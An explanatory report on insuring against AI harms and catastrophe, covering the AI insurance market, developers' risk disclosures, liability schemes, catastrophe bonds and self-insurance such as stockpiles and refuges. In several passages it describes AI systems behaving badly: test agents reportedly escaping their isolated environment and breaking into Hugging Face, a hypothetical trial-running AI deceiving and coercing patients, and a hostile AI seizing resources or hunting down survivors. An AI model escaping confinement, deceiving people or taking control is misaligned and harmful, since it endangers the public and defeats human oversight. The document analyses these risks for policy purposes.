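The company also makes a smaller estimate, that failing to insure AI would cost the United States about $200 billion of output over ten years. It starts with the International Monetary Fund's forecast that AI will raise American output by up to 5.4%, and assumes that this gain is proportional to a score for how ready the country is for AI, which is now 0.77. The company supposes that the score falls to 0.71 if insurers do badly and rises to 0.79 if they do well, a difference worth $205 billion. Like the larger totals, this estimate depends on judgement, because almost all of it follows from the choice of 0.71 and 0.79, which is a guess about how much insurers matter.

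By one hopeful estimate, businesses could buy billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030, but insurers would have to pool incident data, agree on standards and test customers' systems regularly instead of relying on an annual questionnaire. The best precedent in the report is anaesthesia. After premiums rose in the 1970s, American insurers and anaesthetists set up a project that analysed confidential claims data to find safer practices, and doctors who adopted them paid premiums 15% to 25% lower. Deaths fell from 1 patient in 10,000 in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, and the report counts the project among the main causes. But anaesthetists are numerous, their accidents are mostly independent, and their work changes slowly. According to the report, the length of task an AI agent can complete alone doubles about every four months, which would make last year's claims a poor guide to next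 year's.

The company that led the report sells AI insurance and would profit if businesses bought more of it. One of its founders used to work at Anthropic, and it has backing from the Lloyd's insurance market. The report's many contributors include employees of insurers, brokers, Anthropic and OpenAI, although only the lead author endorses every claim. Its evidence of demand also comes from the industry, in a survey by the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank. Over 90% of the business leaders surveyed wanted cover for generative AI, and more than two-thirds would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. An extra 10% might pay for cover against ordinary mistakes, but it would fall far short of the price of covering heavily correlated losses, which can be several times the fair premium.

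### Reasons to discount the alarm

Some lawyers and brokers think the gap in cover is narrower than headlines imply. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), by the London law firm Stewarts, advises businesses not to assume that every danger from AI agents requires a new kind of insurance. A Bloomberg Law article advises policyholders to worry more about old exclusions, such as those for data or professional services, than about new ones that name AI. Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's broking business, says there is too little cover for AI risks but that this is changing.

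Some of the statistics also make the retreat look larger than it is. The Geneva Association published a grid, based on Aon's work, of 14 kinds of AI risk against eight kinds of corporate insurance. Of the 112 squares, 13 show cover as available, nine as limited and 90 as excluded. But a business needs only one policy that pays for each loss. Nobody buys employment insurance to pay for a patent dispute, so many of those 90 squares would show no cover even without a retreat.

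Lawsuit counts also need careful reading. Testudo counted a 978% rise in cumulative American lawsuits over generative AI between 2021 and 2025, but a cumulative total can only rise, and this one started soon after the technology did. Eling's four databases of incidents and lawsuits grew by 30% to 62% a year, and he warns that growing use of AI and changes in reporting explain part of that growth. These caveats don't weaken Kalinich's point, because a correlated failure could ruin an insurer even in a year when ordinary claims were falling.

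### How OpenAI and Anthropic carry their own risk

AI developers have to bear the losses they can't insure. Anthropic said so in October 2026 in its S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes its warning that after a catastrophic AI incident "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have enough capacity. Anthropic is telling investors that they may have to pay. This isn't a forecast, since companies list even unlikely dangers in these filings to protect themselves from lawsuits.

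CSIS says that Anthropic paid its $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own balance sheet. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that insurance did not fully pay for the settlement and that the company has promised to reimburse others for losses without any upper limit.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as showing that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, so the settlement would take about 1% of it. If a court held Anthropic liable for $100 billion of direct damage, paying for it would take about three-quarters. The company has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing, and a disaster would probably make it much harder to raise money. Anthropic's cash is therefore good protection against lawsuits over copyright or a chatbot's bad advice, but not against a catastrophe.

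OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered setting up a captive, an insurance company owned by the business it insures. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for years. The parent pays premiums to the captive, which pays the parent's claims and can buy reinsurance for part of the risk. Without reinsurance, a captive is a form of risk retention because the money stays within the group. It can ensure money is available when claims arrive, but it doesn't increase the total the group can pay.

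### When agents break into other companies

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Stewarts uses the attack to ask who could claim for such an event.

The victim of a cyberattack by an AI has the better chance of an insurance payout. Cyber policies typically cover unauthorised access to a company's systems, whether by a person or an AI, and few insurers have adopted AI exclusions that would change this. They could pay for restoring data and for lost business. However, insurers now widely exclude state-sponsored attacks.

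The company that ran the agent may have more trouble getting its insurers to pay. Its cyber policy won't automatically cover attacks on other people. Its professional liability policy generally requires a wrongful act, so a claimant would have to show that the company failed to take reasonable steps. Proving that the agent had gone rogue would probably not be enough. An insurer might also refuse to pay on the grounds that the harm was deliberate. Stewarts argues that intent is a human state of mind and that courts should not attribute an agent's apparent intent to the company, but no court has settled the question.

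The payout could also depend on whether the insurer counts a series of losses as one event or several. Suppose a policy pays up to $25 million per event, with no annual limit, and the customer bears the first $1 million of each event. An AI agent breaks into 100 companies and does $800,000 of damage at each. If the break-ins are one event, the insurer pays $25 million towards a loss of $80 million. If they are 100 events, each loss falls below $1 million and the insurer pays nothing. With ten break-ins costing $10 million each, the customer does better if they are counted separately, receiving $90 million instead of $25 million.

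So far the incidents have changed the debate about cover more than the cover itself. The three exclusion forms were available six months before the Hugging Face attack, so they can't be a response to it. Verisk has since said that it is considering further optional exclusions, including one for AI agents. But Cowbell's new policy explicitly covers agents that exceed their authority, though only for smaller businesses that use AI. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a new White House AI task force, has suggested that insurers could use a company's internal safety reports to deny cover to its directors. That might make directors take the reports seriously, or discourage them from putting problems in writing.

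## Compulsory cover, state backstops and catastrophe bonds

An AI developer without enough insurance pays for a disaster with its own money, and victims get nothing more once that money is gone. A company that cannot pay for the harm it causes is called judgment-proof. Suppose a firm worth $50 billion trains a system that has a 1% chance of doing $5 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $50 billion, the firm's entire value. But the owners can lose no more than the firm, so their expected loss is 1% of $50 billion, or $0.5 billion.

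The owners therefore have too little reason to prevent the disaster, and even less to limit the damage. Tests that halved the chance of disaster would be worth $25 billion to the world but only $0.25 billion to the owners, who would refuse to spend $1 billion on them. A containment system that cut the damage from $5 trillion to $1 trillion would be worth $40 billion to the world and nothing to the owners, because either claim would bankrupt the firm. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who works on AI liability, argues in Noema magazine that once a disaster is big enough to ruin a company, a bigger one costs it nothing extra.

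A small effect works in the opposite direction. If an accident ruins the firm, the victims take whatever it has left, so the owners would have lost the money spent on safety anyway. This makes the expected cost of safety spending to the owners slightly less than the amount spent. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that the effect is smaller for rarer accidents. At a 1% risk, $1 billion of tests costs the owners about $0.99 billion.

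A scheme to correct these incentives can compensate victims, make the harm less likely, or both. The main proposals differ in whether the developer pays before it trains a model, after a smaller accident, or every year to an insurer or investors.

### A state indemnity with a fee for risk

Governments pay for many disasters whether or not they promised to, because they cannot credibly refuse to help victims or rescue an essential industry. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that the state make this implicit guarantee explicit and charge AI developers for it in advance.

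A government agency would list possible disasters and estimate how much harm each would do. Experts would then estimate how likely a model of a given size is to cause each disaster within a given time. The fee would be the probability multiplied by the harm, and a developer would owe it for each training run above a certain size. Trout measures size by the number of calculations in the run, adjusted for how efficient the algorithms are. The agency would repeat the survey regularly, perhaps every year, and keep the fee scale fixed between surveys. A developer that had skipped the last survey would not be allowed to train a large model.

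For the firm in the example, the fee would be $50 billion, which is everything it has, so it would have to abandon the project or make it safer. If better testing convinced the experts that the risk was 0.01%, the fee would fall to $0.5 billion.

All this depends on honest estimates, which are hard to reward. Forecasters usually earn money by being right, but nobody can check a forecast of a disaster that has never happened. Trout's solution is the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert answers a question and also predicts how the others will answer it. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than the group predicted. If x is the share of experts who gave an answer and y is the share that the group predicted on average (using the geometric mean), everyone who gave that answer scores

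ln(x/y).

Suppose the survey question is whether a certain kind of model has more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe. The experts predict that 25% will say yes, but 40% do. Each expert who says yes earns ln(0.40/0.25), or 0.47 points, and each who says no loses 0.22 points. Experts also earn points for predicting the others' answers accurately.

Experts do best by answering honestly because their own opinions are evidence of what others think. An expert who has seen alarming test results will expect more yes answers than colleagues who have not seen them will. She will therefore expect yes to be more common than the group predicts, which makes yes her best answer. This reasoning holds only if she believes that enough of the others are honest too.

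Developers would be tempted to understate the danger because they pay the fee. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee but counting them towards its rivals' fees. Developers could then lower their fees only by colluding, and each would gain by breaking the agreement. The rule could also tempt them to exaggerate the danger to raise their rivals' fees, so the reward for honesty would have to outweigh that advantage. Trout would make most of the respondents independent experts, fine collusion heavily, reward whistleblowers, and forbid private polls just before the official one.

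If most experts make the same honest mistake, the scoring method rewards them for it, and the fee will be wrong too. The method's advantage over inspections is that developers can reveal how dangerous their systems are without revealing how they work. Trout says the available studies are consistent with the theory but researchers need to test it more.

He would return some of the revenue to safety research through a matching formula called quadratic financing. Safety research benefits every developer, including those that did not pay for it, so each has a reason to let others pay. Under the formula, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of its private contributions. A project that receives $4 million from one developer gets no top-up, but one that receives $1 million from each of four developers gets another $12 million from the state, for a total of $16 million.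 The formula favours research that many developers find useful, but a developer that split its own $4 million among four false names would also attract the $12 million, so the state would have to police this kind of fraud.

### Punitive damages for near misses

American courts can award punitive damages on top of compensation. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes using them after smaller harms to make developers pay for catastrophes that they risked but did not cause.

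*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill and sue. The company presumably thought the system would behave, and was lucky that the system revealed the problem while doing only limited harm. The court would award the patients compensation and then consider how much worse the harm might have been.

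The punitive damages for one plaintiff would be

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA).

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for any court to compensate, judged by what the company should have known when it trained or released the system. CP is this plaintiff's compensation and CT is the total compensable harm, so CP/CT is the plaintiff's share. EP is an elasticity, the percentage by which catastrophic risk falls when precautions cut this plaintiff's expected harm by 1%, and EA is the average of EP over all plaintiffs. The last fraction, EP/EA, measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is connected with the catastrophe.

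In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, Weil imagines a system that carries a 0.01% risk of a million deaths and a 0.0001% risk of human extinction. The expected loss is 100 lives from the first risk and 8,000 from the second, or 8,100 in total. At $10 million per life, roughly the figure that American regulators use, the expected loss in dollars, N, is $81 billion. A patient who suffered a tenth of the compensable harm would receive $8.1 billion if the injury had an average connection with the catastrophe, and twice that if the connection were twice as strong.

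These sums would go to people who suffered modest injuries, and none would go to the victims of a catastrophe. They are meant to deter, and how well they do so depends on how often smaller harms occur first. If the firm worth $50 billion in the earlier example has a one-in-ten chance of a smaller accident reaching court, and the court awards N, which is $50 billion, the firm expects to pay $5 billion. To make up for the nine times in ten when no case arises, the court would have to award $500 billion, which the firm could not pay. The expected cost to the owners is therefore at most about $5 billion, ten times the original $0.5 billion but a tenth of the expected harm.

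Trout objects that courts have never used punitive damages in this way and that doing so might violate the Constitution's guarantee of due process. According to AXRP, current law requires malice or recklessness and limits the ratio of punitive damages to compensation. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards far above a single-digit multiple of compensation would be lawful. If the patients' injuries in the example came to $10 million, $81 billion would be 8,100 times as much. Trout also thinks that juries would estimate the risks erratically, and that a company might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research. A fee for each training run would give the company a clearer signal of which dangers to reduce.

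Weil replies that juries need not be accurate as long as they are not biased, because companies respond to what they expect to pay on average. He also objects to charging for risk in advance. A carbon tax works because every tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage, but two AI systems of the same size may differ greatly in safety. A court that has seen how a system failed knows more about its risks than an official who had to estimate them beforehand.

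The main question is whether dangerous systems will fail in small ways first. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil accepts that liability deals poorly with catastrophes that are unlikely to be preceded by smaller failures. He also concedes in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* that companies might suppress small failures without doing much about large ones. He therefore gives much weight to the connection between small and large failures. Technical researchers would have to measure it, and nobody yet has a reliable method.

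### Catastrophe bonds

Weil has also proposed that developers raise money from investors through catastrophe bonds like those that cover hurricanes. He wrote the proposal, *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026), with Daniel Reti, who runs a start-up that measures AI risk. A separate company would sell the bonds and keep the investors' money in safe assets. The developer would pay the investors a yearly return, known as the coupon. If a catastrophe defined in the contract occurred, some or all of the money would go towards claims and the investors would lose it. Otherwise they would get it back when the bond ended.

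Because investors put up the money in advance, the insurer cannot go bankrupt before paying. However, the bonds would cover little of a large catastrophe. Reti and Weil guess that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would demand a coupon of 10% to 14%, which is that 2% plus four to six times as much again. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds would provide $350 million to $500 million. Reti and Weil think that this could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, but even $5 billion would cover only 5% of the losses from a catastrophe with $100 billion of direct damage.

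The coupon would also depend on an independent index of each developer's safety practices, so that safer companies paid less. This incentive would be weak at the initial size. A developer paying $10 million a year at 14% has about $71 million of cover, and would save less than $3 million a year by reducing its coupon to 10%. Reti and Weil say the leading laboratories already spend hundreds of millions a year on safety and compliance. The index might matter more for the information it makes public, since investors would not buy until developers had submitted to audits and published measurements of risk.

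The contract must also define what counts as a catastrophe. Paying only after a court awards damages is accurate but slow. Paying after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of resources above a certain value, is faster, but the event is hard to define. For example, it may be unclear whether resources count if they are in the name of a person whom the AI controls. A payout triggered by the whole industry's losses avoids arguments over which company was responsible, but it makes careful developers share the cost of losses caused by careless ones.

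Because an AI catastrophe would probably also lower the price of technology shares, Reti and Weil suggest that investors in the bonds could bet against those shares. This hedging would transfer the loss, not reduce it, because somebody would have to take the other side of the bet. They add that if the bonds did not sell at plausible prices, this would suggest that the risk was higher than developers assumed. It could equally mean that investors did not trust the definition of a catastrophe.

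### Compulsory insurance and a developers' mutual

A judgment-proof company has no reason to buy insurance against claims it will never pay, so several proposals would make insurance compulsory. Weil proposes that a regulator estimate the worst harm a system could do and require that much cover. The developer could release the system if it found an insurer willing to sell it an affordable policy. He thinks this would restrain developers who sincerely believe the danger is negligible, because they would have to persuade someone more cautious. In a February talk at Harvard College (2026), he still favoured cover requirements that rise with a model's dangerous abilities.

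The size of available policies limits the idea. Weil told AXRP that policies top out at around $10 billion, and Trout puts the most cover any company can assemble at $20 billion. If the firm in the example bought $20 billion of cover at the fair premium, it would pay $0.2 billion, raising the cost of its risk from $0.5 billion to $0.7 billion, while the expected harm would remain $50 billion.

Trout therefore bases his case mainly on other causes of carelessness. Developers are racing for market share, they benefit from one another's safety research without funding it, and the company willing to build the most powerful system fastest is probably the one that most underestimates the danger. Insurance could help with all three, and it could also make smaller developers less judgment-proof. A law could instead require companies to hold a minimum amount of their own money. Trout reports that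 this may work better than insurance when a company mainly controls how likely an accident is, while insurance may work better when the company mainly controls how bad the accident is.

Trout argues that the design of the law matters a great deal. He expects little improvement in safety from a law that would require many businesses to carry about $100 million of cover for any harm from AI. Insurers would compete to sell these policies, exclude catastrophes if they could, and wait to learn the right price from claims. The largest developers would use captives, which are insurers that they own.

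He recommends a law that applies only to the few most advanced developers, requires at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, and forbids exclusions for dangers such as biological weapons or infrastructure collapse. Captive insurers that cover only their parent company would not qualify, since they have no independent reason to challenge the parent's managers.

No ordinary insurer would sell these policies. Insurers told Trout that they would charge about 6% to 10% of the limit for cover of up to a few hundred million dollars, and he expects them not to offer limits well above $500 million. He would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. A mutual returns its surplus to its members, who could lend it their engineers and would have a reason to watch one another. If developers refused, the state could force existing insurers to share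 the risk in a joint association, which would charge more. Trout and colleagues also list mutuals, catastrophe bonds and government backstops among the ways to cover the largest AI risks.

A mutual with five members would split a $2 billion claim into manageable shares of $400 million each, but it would cover victims only up to $2 billion. It might also share its owners' optimism about the risk. Trout proposes requiring a strong credit rating, so that the mutual could not easily give in to pressure for low premiums. That would protect its ability to pay, though a rating agency knows even less about AI than the developers do.

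### Lessons from nuclear power and terrorism

The American nuclear industry has had compulsory insurance and capped liability since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Since 2024 each large plant has had to carry $500 million of private liability insurance. If claims from an accident exceed that, every reactor operator in the country owes up to about $166 million per reactor, in instalments, which would bring the total to roughly $16 billion. Congress decides whether to give victims anything beyond that, and no amount is set in advance.

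Different parts of the Act affect operators' care differently. In the early decades, the government promised to indemnify operators for up to $500 million in return for a fee. The fee was a fixed rate times the plant's maximum power. Trout points out that it therefore gave operators no reason to take care over anything except the plant's size. A fee based on the size of an AI model would have the same flaw unless the survey also asked about each developer's precautions.

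Private insurers did more. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums to what it finds. Plant operators also insure their property through a mutual, whose members must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects them and shares good practice. Trout describes how the institute, after a utility ignored its warnings, took them to the utility's board and the federal regulator and had its top executives removed. Operators have reason to care about each other's safety, since each may have to pay for another's accident. But the federal regulator has inspected the same plants throughout, so it is hard to tell how much of the industry's safety record is due to insurers.

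Trout wants a similar regime for AI developers. They alone would be liable for catastrophic accidents, even if they were not negligent, up to a legal cap. He suggests that a cap much above $200 billion would make them do less without making them more careful. In the example, a $200 billion cap with full insurance would raise the expected cost to $2 billion, which is four times what the uninsured owners face and 4% of the expected harm. Someone who fears extinction might not object to developers doing less.

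Insurers withdrew terrorism cover after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 obliged them to offer it in return for federal help. Under terms Congress set in 2019, the government can pay once an attack causes $200 million of insured losses. Each insurer bears losses up to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the relevant lines, and the government pays 80% of the rest. The programme covers no more than $100 billion of losses in a year, which happens to match the direct damage in the worst AI catastrophe Trout and colleagues describe.

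The government charges nothing for this promise in advance, although it can recover money afterwards through a surcharge on policyholders. The promise therefore gives building owners no direct reason to improve security. However, the Act restored the supply of cover, and Trout notes that insurers worked on modelling terrorism once they had to sell cover for it. Insurers can also do less about attacks than about accidents, because an attacker may pass over a well-guarded building and choose another.

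### Do insurers make their clients safer?

Trout's 2025 article sets out a debate among legal scholars over whether insurers act as private regulators. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in 2012 that they do, by collecting data on accidents, setting conditions for cover and charging more for dangerous behaviour. Car insurers, for example, paid for crash tests long before the government ran its own, and lobbied for compulsory airbags. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in 2022 that insurers often do little of this. Once an insurer's advice has made a customer safer, a rival can offer that customer a lower premium without having paid for the advice.

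Evidence is mixed on whether insurance makes policyholders more careful. In one American study, drivers who let their insurer monitor them were safer than average to begin with, and then became 30% safer. Another study found strong signs that car insurance makes drivers less careful. Some cyber insurers hire lawyers who help clients keep damaging findings about a breach hidden. An insurer that pays liability claims can reduce its costs by preventing harm or by helping its client avoid blame, and the second may be cheaper.

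Trout proposes two conditions under which insurance reduces risk overall. There must be a problem to correct, such as a client that is judgment-proof or overconfident, and the insurer must have enough at stake to outweigh the moral hazard that its policy creates. He expects this mostly with rare, severe accidents that harm third parties, where the insurer has a few large clients and little competition, and where the law makes legal manoeuvring useless. Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. Cover for frequent small spills sometimes made matters worse, but cover for large ones, such as leaks from underground tanks, seems to have reduced them.

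Trout persuasively explains why nuclear insurers behave differently from cyber insurers, but he relies mostly on theory and does not try to measure the effects. He works for a company that sells AI insurance, although he says it did not fund the research. Most of today's AI insurance does not meet his conditions, because it has small limits, competing sellers and unsettled liability. The article therefore supports the unusual law he proposes much more than it supports the existing market.

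Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff object that insurers will struggle to tell a safe AI developer from a dangerous one. Trout concedes much of this but replies that even a crude premium based on the size of the business would discourage companies from expanding too fast, and that insurers can require particular precautions without knowing how much each one reduces the risk. His case studies suggest that unforeseen dangers are a more serious problem. Insurers have coped fairly well with dangers they knew about but could not measure, and badly with those they had not imagined, such as the September 11 attacks and the long business closures during the Covid-19 pandemic.

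### What still works for extinction

No scheme can compensate anyone for extinction, and a state that promised to do so would be as judgment-proof as a company. But having to pay a charge beforehand can influence what a developer does. The table compares the four proposals on compensation and on advance charges to developers.

| Scheme | Money for victims of a survivable catastrophe | Effect on the risk of extinction |
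|---|---|---|
| State indemnity | Whatever the state agrees to pay | Direct, through the fee |
| Punitive damages | None, since the money goes to victims of smaller harms | Direct, but only if a smaller harm comes first |
| Catastrophe bonds | $350 million to $500 million at first | Indirect, and weak at first |
| Compulsory insurance through a mutual | About $2 billion | Indirect |

Catastrophe bonds and compulsory insurance can make extinction less likely only through the precautions that investors or insurers demand. Some precautions, such as preventing a model from copying itself to outside computers, could plausibly do so. Others, such as limiting how many customers depend on one model, are much less likely to, because they could prevent a worldwide breakdown without making a hostile system any safer. Insurers have no financial reason to care which precautions reduce the risk of extinction,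 because they would never pay a claim for it.

Trout's fee does not need this overlap, because the experts can estimate the chance of extinction itself. Trout says that for such risks the scheme is a Pigouvian tax, a charge equal to an activity's expected harm to others. It resembles the apocalypse insurance that Soares proposed, except that the state keeps the money and spends it on the public's behalf. The state has some reason to save fees for claims after a survivable catastrophe, but saving them for an extinction would be pointless, so it makes sense to spend that part immediately on safety research or other prevention.

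The fee would be very large even for small risks. At $10 million per life, a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people would incur a fee of $80 billion, more than the firm in the example is worth. The fee would then act as a ban unless the firm could convince the experts that its system was safer. A developer in a country without the scheme could expose the same people to the risk without paying anything.

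## Self-insurance against AI catastrophe

Fees, bonds and compulsory cover change who pays for an AI catastrophe and how careful developers are, but they do not provide food while ports are shut. Governments and households can also prepare so that a catastrophe does less damage if it comes, and Ehrlich and Becker call this kind of preparation self-insurance.

How much a measure helps depends on the catastrophe. An engineered pandemic spreads from person to person, so keeping apart protects people. When power or payment networks fail, people risk hunger, cold and untreated illness until the networks work again. Unlike these, a hostile AI may adapt to whatever people have prepared.

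| Measure | Engineered pandemic | Infrastructure failure | Hostile AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food and medical stockpiles | Let people stay apart and treat the sick | Keep people alive until repairs | Help only survivors whom the AI leaves alone |
| Essential services that run without AI | Help a little | The main defence | Remove one means of controlling people |
| Offline backups | Help a little | Shorten the recovery | Preserve knowledge for any survivors |
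| Refuges | Strong, if residents enter before the infection does | Rarely necessary | Weak if the AI searches for them |
| Settlements off Earth | Strong once they can do without Earth | Weak while they need supplies | Weak if they share Earth's software |

### What the measures involve

The 2023 survey *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* warns that attackers have an advantage over defenders in an engineered pandemic, and notes that the Covid-19 lockdowns caused a global recession while millions of people still died. Stockpiles make a lockdown easier to bear, because a household with three months of food doesn't need to shop. Masks and protective clothing are more reliable things to stockpile than drugs, since nobody knows in advance which drugs would work against a new pathogen.

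Basic food is cheap. A person can live for a year on about 220 kg of grain, which would cost $66 at $300 a tonne. A year's supply for eight billion people would cost about $530 billion before storage and transport, and buying it quickly would push up the price. This is a minimum, because people would not stay healthy for long on grain alone.

For infrastructure, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends independent backups, alternative communications, spare capacity and procedures for working when AI systems are unavailable or unsafe. Two payment systems that rely on the same AI model are not independent, because they can fail on the same day. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) gives another example of this mistake, storing the plan for a power cut on a computer.

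Much of the cost of a fallback goes to keeping staff in practice. A hospital's paper charts are of little use if the only nurses who could calculate a dose by hand have retired. Offline copies of data are cheaper to maintain. A recent copy of its ledger can allow a bank to reopen after an attack, when even a solvent bank might otherwise not know whom it owes. The bank also needs a copy from before the intrusion, since an AI that had been inside its systems for months could have altered the recent ones.

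Refuges are meant to protect people from the worst pandemics. The philosopher Karim Jebari has proposed underground refuges that are isolated, self-sufficient and always occupied, because a pathogen with a long incubation period could infect people before they knew to hide. Nick Beckstead has argued that new refuges would add little, because isolated peoples, submarine crews and existing shelters already offer some protection. But those groups were not formed to restart a civilisation, and a submarine crew must come ashore when its food runs out, perhaps while the pathogen is still spreading.

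Cotton-Barratt and colleagues do not estimate the cost of a refuge. Five years of grain for 100 residents would cost about $33,000. Paying each resident $100,000 a year to live underground would bring wages alone to $50 million over the same period. That is a small sum for a government, and a country could afford several refuges.

Settlements on other planets could protect against a danger that affects the whole Earth at once, such as a toxin throughout the atmosphere. But Cotton-Barratt and colleagues treat them as a future possibility and note that some scholars expect expansion into space to create new risks. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) sets a demanding test, requiring a settlement to protect against a specific threat better than feasible alternatives do, after allowing for its cost and for whatever it shares with Earth. Protected sites on Earth already have air pressure,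 gravity and water. A war could cut off a settlement's launches, and shared software could carry a fault or an attack to it.

### Three chances to stop an extinction

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues divide defences against extinction into three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience ensures that some people survive and can recover. Prevention is self-protection. Response and resilience are self-insurance against the catastrophe, but they are also self-protection against extinction because they make it less likely.

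Let q₁ be the chance that prevention fails, q₂ the chance that response then fails, and q₃ the chance that resilience fails after both. The probability of extinction is

q₁·q₂·q₃.

Suppose the three chances are 10%, 20% and 5%. The probability of extinction is then 0.1%, and that of a global catastrophe with survivors is 1.9%. The table shows how halving one of the chances changes these probabilities.

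| | Global catastrophe with survivors | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| Halve the chance that prevention fails | 0.95% | 0.05% |
| Halve the chance that response fails | 0.95% | 0.05% |
| Halve the chance that resilience fails | 1.95% | 0.05% |

Halving the chance that prevention, response or resilience fails halves the risk of extinction, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise asking which of the three chances the available money could halve the most times. Better resilience slightly raises the probability of a survivable catastrophe, because some catastrophes that would have killed everyone leave survivors instead. If the same money would reduce extinction risk equally in each case, someone who also cares about survivable catastrophes should therefore put prevention or response first.

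The argument for funding all three layers is that spending on each has diminishing returns. If the first halving of a layer's chance of failure costs $1 billion and the second costs $4 billion, a budget of $3 billion can halve each layer's chance of failure and cut the risk of extinction to an eighth of its original level. Spending the $3 billion on one layer would only halve the risk. With a budget of $1 billion, there is no reason to spread the money. There is also no point in funding a layer that is almost certain to fail. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of trying to contain a large asteroid strike after impact.

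Response measures deserve the most attention when harm grows in stages. If infections double every four days, acting 12 days earlier means facing one-eighth as many cases. An AI that rapidly improved itself might leave no time to respond.

The formula also covers only extinctions that follow a global catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds a separate term for outcomes that happen without one, such as people gradually and permanently losing control of their future. Stockpiles don't help with a gradual loss of control, because there is no point at which people would open them.

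### An adversary that looks for the refuge

The main objection to this scheme is that a capable adversary would attack all the layers together. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues themselves class an AI that kills people to stop them interfering with its goals as an "agency" risk, in which someone or something deliberately tries to reach everybody. Unlike a virus, such an adversary can anticipate survival plans, prepare against them and search for people sheltering in mines.

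The multiplication is still valid, but this makes the numbers easy to get wrong. Suppose again that the chance of a catastrophe is 10%. In nine catastrophes out of ten there is no adversary, so response fails 10% of the time and resilience 1%. In the tenth, a capable adversary defeats each layer 90% of the time. Over all catastrophes, response fails 18% of the time and resilience would fail 9.9% of the time. Multiplying these averages by 10% gives a risk of extinction of 0.18%, but the correct figure is 0.82%, more than four times as high. The averages understate the risk because resilience has to work in the catastrophes that have already defeated response. Half of these involve the adversary, so resilience fails in about 45% of them.

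In this example the adversary accounts for 99% of the extinction risk. Making refuges perfect against everything else would remove only about 1% of that risk. Reducing their failure rate against the adversary from 90% to 80% would remove ten times as much. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues correctly define the later chances as conditional on the earlier failures, but they say they did not consider interactions between layers.

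One reply is that much of what people fear from AI doesn't involve an adversary that could hunt down survivors. Terrorists who design a virus with an AI system's help may want to kill everyone, but they are unlikely to be able to search every valley and submarine, and a faulty software update has no aims. Refuges and stockpiles are still valuable in these cases. Such cases may kill far more people in expectation than a hostile AI, which is rarer, even if they add little to the risk of extinction.

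The AI may also not look for the last survivors. If it killed people to prevent interference, it might ignore a hundred farmers who couldn't threaten it. But the farmers would still die if it then used their land, water or air for something else.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest that refuges like Jebari's could protect against deliberate adversaries, but they don't estimate by how much. Better concealment might help, but building a refuge leaves purchase records, satellite images and workers who remember the site, and a market in refuge places, as Hanson proposes, would publicize it. A refuge without network connections would at least have to be attacked physically. People cannot test a refuge against an adversary more capable than they are, so any estimate of its failure rate against one is a guess.

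### Survivors, and a use for money

Turning an extinction into a survivable catastrophe saves lives and can make insurance useful. If stockpiles and working hospitals let one person in ten live through a pandemic that would otherwise have killed everyone, about 800 million people survive. Those survivors can use money, so the state backstops and catastrophe bonds described earlier could pay them, provided that the courts and the underlying assets also survived.

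For house fires, self-insurance is a substitute for market insurance. When a catastrophe threatens to kill everyone, self-insurance is a precondition for market insurance, because without survivors there is nothing to insure. Once survival is likely, the two are substitutes again, so a country with large food stores has less need to buy insurance against famine.

The second gain depends on how many people survive and in what condition. A refuge with 100 residents could preserve the species, which matters enormously to anyone who values future generations, but its residents would have little use for money. Stockpiles and fallback systems that keep hundreds of millions alive do more to make insurance useful. Offline copies of records such as land registers and bank ledgers also help, because survivors cannot honour a contract if nobody can show who owned what.

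### Preparing for a rare loss

Self-insurance, such as a grain store against famine, costs the same however rare the loss is, so Ehrlich and Becker's model favors market insurance for rare losses. A worldwide AI catastrophe is presumably rare, but no insurance market can cover much of it.

That leaves the question of how productive self-insurance must be to justify its cost. For someone with logarithmic utility, the first unit spent is worthwhile if it reduces the loss by at least

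1 + [(1 − p)/p]·(wealth after the catastrophe/normal wealth).

The table takes normal wealth as 100.

| Chance of the catastrophe | Needed saving per unit spent, if it leaves 70 | Needed saving per unit spent, if it leaves 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.3 | 1.9 |
| 1% | 70.3 | 10.9 |
| 0.1% | 700.3 | 100.9 |

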